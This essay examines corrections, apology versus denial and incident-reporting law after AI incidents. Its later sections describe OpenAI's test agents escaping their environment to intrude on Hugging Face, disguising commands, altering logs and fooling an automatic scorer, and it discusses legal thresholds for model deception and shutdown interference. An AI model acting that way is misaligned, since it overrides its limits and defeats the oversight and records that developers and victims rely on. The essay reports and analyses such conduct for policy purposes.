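An organisation that finds a mistake in its own statement can publish a dated correction or change the text without telling anyone. News sites often change articles without notice. *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, covers 608,723 articles collected from American publishers over nine months. About 27 percent changed after publication, and on average fewer than 5 percent of the changed articles carried an editor's note or other explicit correction.

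Many changes to a published news story need no note, such as a corrected spelling or a new development in a running story, but others do. The New York Times softened several negative paragraphs in an article about Elon Musk. It later added a correction that covered other changes, including a misspelled name, but not the softened paragraphs. A partial correction can mislead readers who assume it is complete.

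A silent edit reaches only people who read the page afterwards. Those who read the first version keep believing the false cause, and if they return, nothing on the page prompts them to replace it. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky tested something similar with 60 students, in an experiment described by WPSU (2017). The students read pairs of news stories in which the second story gave only the new claim, hinted that it replaced an earlier one, or stated both claims. Stating both worked best. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, also reports that an explicit reminder of the original claim reduced its influence.

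If a pharmacy wrongly told customers that hackers had deleted their orders, its correction should restate the false claim: "On Monday we said that hackers had deleted the orders. That was wrong. Our own ordering agent deleted them." It should do this only if customers have already heard the claim, because in some experiments people referred to a false cause that they had learned of only through its denial.

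Explaining how the mistake arose seems to matter less. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports no evidence that corrections worked better when they attributed the false claim to deception or to honest error. Customers may still want to know why the pharmacy blamed hackers, but the explanation probably won't help them forget the idea.

Openly correcting an error has a drawback. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported a false story that a Canadian had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. Participants then saw a retraction by the CBC, a post by someone else questioning the story, both, or neither. The table shows how the first three groups' answers differed, on four-point scales, from those of people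 who saw neither.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outside criticism only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs far more than it reduced trust. Without any correction, 63 percent of participants thought the story was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53 percent after outside criticism and 19 percent after a retraction.

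Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, argues in News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) that an outlet which waits for others to find its mistake is "going to take the hit anyway". The results only partly support him. People who saw only the criticism trusted the CBC more than people who saw both the criticism and the correction, so an outlet that cared only about trust would have done slightly better by staying silent. But the critic only asked why the CBC had relied on an unreliable source. A critic with proof could do more damage, especially by showing that the outlet had known about the mistake and hidden it. No published experiment appears to compare a dated correction with a silent edit that readers later discover. Even if silence preserves some trust, it leaves many more people with a false belief.

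### Do frequent revisions look incompetent?

Companies may worry that a series of corrections will make them look incompetent, and there is some evidence for this. In *Explain Yourself*, de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026) gave 178 people science and technology news with or without a correction, and with or without an explanation of why corrections are valuable. Corrections lowered readers' opinion of the author's expertise. The explanation raised trust in the article and its author, and offset some of the harm that corrections did to trust in journalism.

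People give less credit for corrections than they say they would. Freitag and colleagues cite surveys in which people claimed to value news organisations that admit mistakes. But in the one earlier experiment they found, Swedish readers trusted an article no more when it included a correction to the price of a water park.

All of these experiments tested a single correction, so they cannot show how people react to a fourth correction in a week. Readers probably treat an added fact differently from a withdrawn one, though this is also untested. The pharmacy could raise its count of affected patients every day without much embarrassment if it had called the first count incomplete. If it blamed hackers on Monday, its software supplier on Tuesday and an employee on Thursday, customers would rightly conclude that it was guessing. It could avoid this by waiting for evidence before blaming anyone.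 If it did change its explanation, hiding the change would give customers another reason to distrust it.

The number of revisions is a poor measure of competence. xAI's account of May 2025 stayed the same but never identified who was responsible, while Anthropic revised its account repeatedly and ended with a much fuller explanation. OpenAI's account of why its models attacked Hugging Face also improved when outside investigators revised it in August 2026. To judge a revision, readers need to see the earlier version and when it changed, and Hugging Face's public revision history showed both.

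## How can trust be repaired before anyone knows what went wrong?

A company that does not yet know why its AI system caused harm can still express regret for the harm, accept responsibility for finding the cause and promise to report back on a fixed date. Apologising for a particular fault, or denying one, is riskier because, in experiments, whether an apology or a denial repairs more trust depends on the kind of fault, which the company can't yet know.

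### Skill and honesty

A breach of trust is called a competence violation if people attribute it to a lack of skill, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to a lack of honesty or principle. The pharmacy's deleted orders could turn out to be either. Most customers would see a lack of skill if a manager had misunderstood the ordering agent's permissions, but a lack of principle if the manager knew that the agent had deleted orders in a trial and switched it on anyway to save money.

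People infer less from a single failure of competence than from a single failure of integrity. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, note that a baseball player who hits one home run is seen as a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, while someone who steals once from an employer is seen as an embezzler for years. One mistake is weak evidence of incompetence because skilled people have bad days, but one dishonest act is strong evidence of bad character because most people assume that honest people never cheat. The researchers therefore expected apologies to work for competence violations, where admitting guilt does little damage and a promise to do better counts for a lot. They expected denial to work better for integrity violations.

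### Apology and denial

In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video in which a recruiter told an applicant that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other of doing it on purpose. She either took responsibility, apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics, and nobody offered any proof.

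The students then rated her integrity from 1 to 7. When she was accused of ignorance, she scored 5.32 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When she was accused of deliberate falsification, she scored 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. The students' willingness to hire her followed the same pattern less strongly, but their ratings of her competence did not follow it.

In the second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by a state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent.

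| Accusation and ruling | Integrity, after apology | Integrity, after denial | Willingness to hire, after apology | Willingness to hire, after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Deliberate, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An applicant who made an honest mistake and falsely denied it scored 2.62 for integrity, almost the same as the 2.63 for an applicant who falsified the return on purpose and admitted it. In effect, the false denial turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. The board's ruling may have contributed, since the board found "malfeasance" in both versions and the word suggests deliberate wrongdoing. But students who read the same ruling after an apology for the honest mistake gave the applicant 4.60, so the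 word cannot explain the whole drop.

An applicant who had falsified the return on purpose lost no perceived integrity by lying about it. Kim and colleagues considered this irrational and suggested that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. However, the lie did reduce the students' willingness to hire her, from 4.07 to 2.82.

An apology can also include an excuse. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, showed 189 students similar videos of an accountant who apologised and blamed either herself or outside circumstances. Taking the blame repaired more trust after a fault of competence, while blaming circumstances repaired more after a fault of integrity. The researchers suggest that after a fault of integrity, even an excuse people doubt may be worth making. But a company's excuse is a claim about the cause, so the pharmacy can't honestly blame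 its supplier's software before its engineers have looked at it.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

Lawyers and press officers often prefer to neither confirm nor deny an allegation. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this response in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, first with 102 graduate business students, using the accountant scenario again, and then with 241 students in Singapore. The second group watched news reports about a chief executive who asked his employees to take a 10 percent pay cut and promised to give up stock worth about the same share of his own pay. A newspaper article then reported that he had received the stock after all. In one version he had known he could not give it up, and in the other he had misunderstood the terms. He either admitted receiving it and expressed regret, denied it, or declined to confirm or deny it "because of the legal issues involved".

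When the fault was ignorance, students rated his integrity at 4.70 after the admission, 3.99 after the denial and 3.60 after the refusal to say. When it was dishonesty, they rated it at 2.27 after the admission, 2.81 after the denial and 2.49 after the refusal. Ferrin and colleagues argue that a refusal combines the weaknesses of the other two responses, since the speaker neither rejects the accusation nor promises to do better. They say people believe an accusation as soon as they understand it and need a reason to stop believing it. In the accountant experiment, however, the refusal led to higher integrity ratings than the less suitable of the other two responses (3.88 against 3.18).

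Both characters presumably knew the truth and would not tell it. A company that says "we do not know yet" is in a different position, provided its audience can tell that it isn't withholding the answer. "We cannot comment while the investigation continues" could mean that the company doesn't know or that it won't say, so many people will reasonably suspect that it is hiding something. The company would do better to say which questions it can't answer and which it won't.

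### When nobody knows which kind of fault it was

On Tuesday the pharmacy knows that its agent deleted the orders, but not which human decisions allowed it to. If the pharmacy apologizes for carelessness, it might admit too much fault or far too little, and if it denies fault, the denial might be false.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing facts. Let *q* be the chance that the accusation turns out to be true, *g* what a speaker gains by denying it instead of apologising if innocent, and *l* what the speaker loses by denying it if guilty. Denial then does better on average only if

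q < g / (g + l).

For an accusation of ignorance, the hiring scores in the table give *g* = 5.31 − 5.20 = 0.11 and *l* = 4.21 − 2.85 = 1.36, so denial gives the better expected score only if the chance of guilt is below about 7 percent. For an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, *g* = 1.29 and *l* = 1.25, and the threshold rises to about 51 percent. These are students' ratings of one imaginary accountant, and no press office should use them as a rule. A company that denies guilt at even odds misleads people even if it later proves innocent, because they will assume that it knows.

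The public also decides for itself what kind of fault occurred. Kim and colleagues point out that the accountant misfiled a tax return in every version, and only the explanation varied. An AI developer may see weak monitoring as an engineering mistake, while its critics see it as a choice to put speed ahead of safety.

### From one accountant to a company or a machine

A company's spokesperson can sincerely deny something and still be wrong, because she depends on what colleagues report. An accountant, by contrast, knows whether she meant to falsify a return.

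Fuoli et al. found that when a company was accused of an integrity violation, denying it repaired more trust than apologising, even when there was strong evidence of guilt. Results from experiments on organisations are mixed, but this one is a reason not to assume that dishonesty always fails.

Other researchers study whether a robot or an AI assistant can regain its user's trust by apologising for its own mistakes. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people followed a robot through a simulated building and then decided whether to follow it again in an emergency. Apologies and promises helped when the robot gave them at the moment of that decision, but not straight after the mistake. Such studies are relevant to whether the pharmacy's staff will rely on the ordering agent again. They are much weaker evidence about whether customers will trust the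 pharmacy, because that depends partly on whether its managers are honest about what they knew. A chatbot's apology also can't replace one from the company, which has to pay compensation and change the permissions.

### How much does the right response matter?

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs built situational crisis communication theory around how much responsibility people assign to an organisation for a crisis. He sorts crises into three groups on this basis. People assign very little responsibility when the organisation is itself a victim, as in a natural disaster or product tampering. They assign somewhat more for technical accidents, and the most for preventable human error and deliberate misconduct. If the organisation has a history of similar crises or of treating people badly, a crisis is as damaging as one in the next group up.

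Coombs then matches responses to the groups. An organisation can deny a false rumour, explain that an accident was unintended, and offer a full apology or compensation when people hold it strongly responsible. He also warns that an excessive apology can make people think the event was worse than it was.

The pharmacy's incident could be classified in each of the three groups within a few weeks. If hackers deleted the orders, the pharmacy is a victim. If a hidden software defect deleted them, it was a technical accident. If a manager gave the agent a permission it should not have had, the cause was human error. The pharmacy can't use the theory to choose a response until the investigation has found the cause, and meanwhile it has a motive to prefer the group that carries the least blame.

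However, Coombs puts some tasks ahead of protecting the organisation's reputation, and an organisation can do all of them before it knows the cause. It should first tell people how to protect themselves, then explain what has happened and what it is doing about it, and express concern for the victims. On Monday, the pharmacy could ask patients to check whether their medicine has arrived and tell them whom to call if it hasn't.

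Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, combined 35 investigations from 24 studies of Coombs's theory. Reputation correlated strongly with the responsibility people assigned (−0.54), but much less with response strategies (0.23). Squaring these figures shows that about 29 percent of the variation in reputation goes along with responsibility and about 5 percent with the response. What people think a company did therefore appears to matter much more than what it says afterwards. The results also varied with the story researchers gave participants, which is a reason not to apply either figure to an AI incident. Coombs replied in *Reflections on a meta-analysis* that every theory has limits and that the analysis helped identify the limits of his.

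### Disclosing bad news first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own wrongdoing before anyone else does, as OpenAI did on 21 July 2026 when it named its models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, pooled six of their own experiments, including those that had not worked well separately. The 1,573 participants, all students in Canada and Spain, read about a man named Brian, either a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor whose patient had suffered complications.

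Students trusted Brian more if he had disclosed the matter himself than if somebody else had. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.13 for trustworthiness, 0.09 for credibility and 0.08 for expertise. Even the largest corresponds to less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

These experiments are particularly useful for incidents of unknown cause because the researchers also looked for something a person could disclose before all the facts were in. In some versions, Brian explained why he was coming forward, and in others, how he and his team had found the problem. Neither explanation added much information about the wrongdoing. In the main experiment, 201 students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when somebody else revealed the donation and 4.75 when he did. The rating rose to 5.63 if he also gave his reasons and to 5.73 if he said how the team had found the problem.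 Across all six experiments, each addition raised trustworthiness and credibility but not perceived expertise, and giving both was no better than giving one.

The pharmacy could do the same on Monday by saying that its staff noticed the gap during a morning check, and that it is telling customers immediately because some may be without medicine. This helps only if the story reflects well on the organisation. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation may have found its problem by luck, or may be confessing because an employee threatened to expose it. The story must also be true. A company that learned of a problem from a victim will lose more than it gains by claiming to have found it internally.

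Speaking first may also reduce the pressure to choose between apology and denial. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* (Claeys and Cauberghe, 2012) found that an organisation that had disclosed a crisis itself needed to give only the objective facts to protect its reputation. If somebody else had broken the news, it needed to add a response such as an apology. This is one of the more encouraging findings for a company that knows what happened but not why, although it comes from a single study.

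Early disclosure seems to help less when people notice that it is a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. In the first stage of *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021), which collected comments from 286 people in South Korea, some regarded early disclosure as self-serving. A company that begins its statement by praising its own openness may therefore lose much of the benefit.

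Most of this research also uses short written scenarios. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, for instance, describes an experiment in which 273 Dutch participants read a scenario and reported their trust in the organisation and their intention to buy from it. Participants in such studies have usually lost nothing, and they answer immediately, before any newspaper has investigated. The studies also usually compare a company that discloses bad news with one whose bad news is revealed by somebody else. They can't show that disclosure is more profitable than silence when the news never comes out, which is what a company tempted to stay silent hopes for.

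### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her.

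In its early messages to some regulators, Cruise reported only that the car had stopped after hitting a woman. The next day its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the event in meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and other agencies. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the video showed the car dragging her, but that nobody from Cruise mentioned this aloud and transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. The footage Cruise showed reporters ended before the car moved off again.

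Some employees had known about the dragging before those meetings and had not told the colleagues who were to brief the officials. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that these colleagues learned of it "on the fly" as they watched the video with regulators. Cruise's leaders were intent on telling the media that their car had not caused the original accident, which was true but also the most flattering fact available. They never updated the press or the public once they knew what else had happened.

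Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and it interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us-versus-them" attitude towards officials and a misunderstanding of what regulators were entitled to expect. It wrote that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

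California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, according to programmer Dan Luu's summary of the inquiry. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the company had paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers had left. The financial penalties were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. In November 2024 it also admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. That admission was considerably more serious than what its own lawyers had found ten months earlier.

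GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the company's end can't be blamed on its misleading account alone. A severe injury would have led to investigations anyway. But the permit suspension and the criminal case both concerned what Cruise had told officials as well as how its car had driven.

On the first morning, Cruise knew that its car had dragged someone, but it could not have known exactly why the software made the car pull over. It could accurately have said, "After the collision, our car moved about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath it, and we do not yet know why." That would have presented the fault as one of engineering. By leaving out the dragging, Cruise gave people good reason to question its honesty as well as its engineering.

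### Being trusted and deserving it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, argues that the aim should be to help people trust only the trustworthy, rather than simply to increase trust, because trusting a dishonest or incompetent organisation is a mistake. To judge who is trustworthy, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. An organisation can help by giving them evidence they can check, and by making sure that it loses something if it lets them down.

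Nearly all the experiments on apology, denial and early disclosure measure only whether people trust the speaker, not whether the speaker deserves it, which is O'Neill's test. Students rated the accountant who lied about deliberate fraud no lower for integrity than the one who confessed, but those who believed the liar was honest were wrong about her. The extra trust that Brian gained by explaining his motives could also be misplaced, because the students could not check whether he meant what he said and an insincere politician could have used the same words.

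To deserve trust after an AI incident, a company mostly needs to take actions that statements can't replace. It can keep the logs, give outside investigators access to them, and compensate the people harmed before every technical question is settled. Some of these actions may justifiably reduce trust for a time, for example if an outside investigator finds that the company ignored a warning.

### What a company can offer on the first day

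Regret for the harm is appropriate whatever the cause turns out to be. The pharmacy can say that it is sorry patients missed their doses. It can also apologise on Monday for not supplying the medicine it had promised, whoever deleted the orders. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this second apology is fairly safe. Applicants who apologised for ignorance and then proved innocent did about as well as those who had denied it. Those who apologised for deliberate wrongdoing that never happened did much worse, which is a good reason not to apologise for "putting profit before safety" until someone has found that the pharmacy did so.

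The company can also take responsibility for finding the cause without accepting or rejecting blame for it. It can do this by naming who is investigating, saying whether anyone outside the company is involved, and giving customers someone to contact. Saying only "we are investigating" commits the company to very little, because nobody can tell when the investigation has stopped.

A date lets customers check whether the promise was kept. It should be the date of a report on what engineers have checked so far, which they can guarantee to publish even if they haven't found the cause. Each report that arrives on time gives customers some evidence of reliability that they can judge without technical knowledge. A missed date is a new breach of trust that customers can easily see. OpenAI had set no date for its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, so nobody could say whether it was late.

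None of the experiments tested these three commitments together. Regret for the harm is also weaker than the apologies that worked in the experiments, because those admitted fault. Expressing regret alone is honest only while the cause is unknown. Once the pharmacy learns that its manager gave the agent permission to delete orders, "we are sorry that this happened" leaves out a fact that customers need, and the pharmacy owes them an apology for that decision.

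## Who must be told, and who may speak while the investigation is open?

Companies that build the most powerful AI models have to report a few kinds of severe incident to a government office, usually within days. The main AI reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union don't require them to tell the public. They may also announce their own theory of the cause during an investigation, which an aircraft manufacturer may not do in the United States. The main limits on what they say are the state AI laws, which ban misleading statements, and securities law, which protects investors.

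### Four reporting rules

California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

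Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

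The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Incomplete first report | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | A short statement is enough, and the developer may amend it | None to the reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
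| RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | Same as California | None to the reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Expressly allowed, with a complete report to follow | No duty to publish |
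| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Allowed, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | No duty to publish |

A developer can file under any of these rules before it knows the full cause. On California's form, it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether it was using the model internally. A developer that later learns more "may" amend its report under both California's and New York's laws, but neither provision obliges it to correct the report if it gives the wrong cause on day 15 and finds the right one on day 40. The EU code's regular updates are better suited to an investigation whose conclusions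 keep changing.

Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the link can be indirect, for example when a doctor harms a patient by relying on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This could keep a hurried repair from destroying evidence.

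The date a reporting deadline starts can matter more than its length. Suppose the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable everywhere, and each deadline had started on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. New York's deadline would have expired on 23 July, the EU code's five-day limit on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these rules would have required it to tell an official. But its staff had recognised on 27 June that agents were using a shared server to reach other systems. If that had been enough for a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident had occurred, New York's deadline would have passed on 30 June, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

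The pharmacy has not trained a frontier model, so neither state law would require it to report its deleted orders. The developer of the model inside its ordering agent might have to report them if one of the 90 patients who missed doses was hospitalized. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" is reportable, but neither law defines loss of control. Misreading an instruction might not count, and the pharmacy's engineers may need three months to find out whether the agent misread one. Health and privacy laws could still require the pharmacy to notify someone.

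### Why the July intrusion fell below the state thresholds

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the intrusion and concluded that it arguably had not. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury
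- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Nobody was hurt in the intrusion, and the known damage was far less than a billion dollars. That leaves deception, which counts only if it also happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

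Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had learned to disguise one command as another. Agents also altered some activity logs, though not the ones OpenAI used to produce its transcripts. However, the investigators found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether fooling a developer's software counts as deception "against the frontier developer".

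The exemption for evaluations in California's reporting rules probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI. It applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to bring that behaviour out. ExploitGym was designed to test whether models could attack the programs it gave them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the rules as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exemption sound broader than it is.

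The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side of whether the intrusion met it. The legal definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the intrusion involved both. But the risk must also be of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries was far below that threshold.

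Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The findings about faked commands came out sixteen days later. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it leaves open whether the later findings would have met it.

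The law's reporting requirement is circular when the cause of an incident is unknown. A developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive and how much danger this revealed before it knows whether it must report, but the report is supposed to help officials answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an incident is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety measures. Developers could send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. Because this would produce many more reports, Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of them.

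Booth reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version New York's legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, made a similar claim about SB 1047, his stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both men were defending their own bills. But OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

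California may still change its requirements. Kuang (2026) reported in September, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, that the governor had ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. The governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents as one thing the state still has to ensure.

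Confidentiality makes it hard to judge how well the current law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Journalists cannot check because reports are exempt from public-records requests. The reason for this secrecy is that a report may describe an unrepaired security flaw, but that reason weakens once the flaw is repaired.

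### The ban on misleading statements

Both state laws also forbid frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban can apply to a press release, whether or not the incident was reportable. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

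The ban might be hard to enforce against a statement like OpenAI's claim of 21 July that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". A prosecutor would first have to show that the claim concerned the management of catastrophic risk, not just ordinary computer security. OpenAI could then answer that its writers made the claim in good faith. But the claim must also be reasonable, and a court might ask why nobody had checked with the staff who had seen earlier escapes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

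In New York, a large developer that breaks the ban or fails to report an incident will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The ban poses little risk to a company that doesn't claim to know the cause, but more to one that reassures people about safeguards it hasn't checked.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. If the bill became law, it would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

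Its threshold is much lower than the state laws'. Unintended behaviour would be reportable if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Some behaviour would be reportable even if it did no harm, such as when a system interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The department would therefore learn of near misses that California's law leaves out.

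The bill could also help investigators find causes. If the department issued an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and the department would have to check that it had complied. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. When setting a fine, officials would consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily.

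However, the bill might not have covered the July intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Lawyers could argue that the test was no longer a test once the agents were on another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

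The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), nevertheless claims that the bill "addresses the problems" the intrusion caused. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft was already finished on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. Congress could fix this by changing the bill to exclude only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

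Non-public information that companies submitted under the bill would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the bill would inform officials more than the public. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

### When the audience includes investors

American securities law makes it risky to tell investors part of the truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, where the company leaves out a fact needed to keep its own words from misleading. If the pharmacy had shareholders, "we have restored every order" could be a half-truth, provided the missed doses were important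 to those shareholders. Saying nothing would not break that rule, although another rule might require disclosure.

On 22 October 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, announced settlements with four technology companies over this kind of wording. All four had found intruders in their systems after hackers tampered with software from SolarWinds. The table summarises the SEC's allegations.

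| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions, in which attackers took gigabytes of data | Described the risk as hypothetical | $4 million |
| Avaya | Attackers had reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage, as well as emails | Mentioned access to a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | Attackers had entered its systems | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
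| Mimecast | What kind of code attackers had taken, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | Disclosed the attack but left out those details | $990,000 |

Unisys and Check Point used a general warning to hide an event they knew about, while Avaya and Mimecast admitted an event but made it sound smaller. An AI developer could make either mistake. "Our agents could take actions we did not intend" is a reasonable warning until an agent has done so. After that, saying "could" misleads investors, even if nobody knows why the agent did it. A company that has found that 145 files were taken can report that number before it knows who took them.

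These cases are a weaker precedent than the penalties suggest. The companies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, so no court tested the SEC's findings. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the SEC of judging the companies in hindsight and warned that other companies would respond by filling their reports with unimportant details. In November 2025 the SEC also dropped its case against SolarWinds itself.

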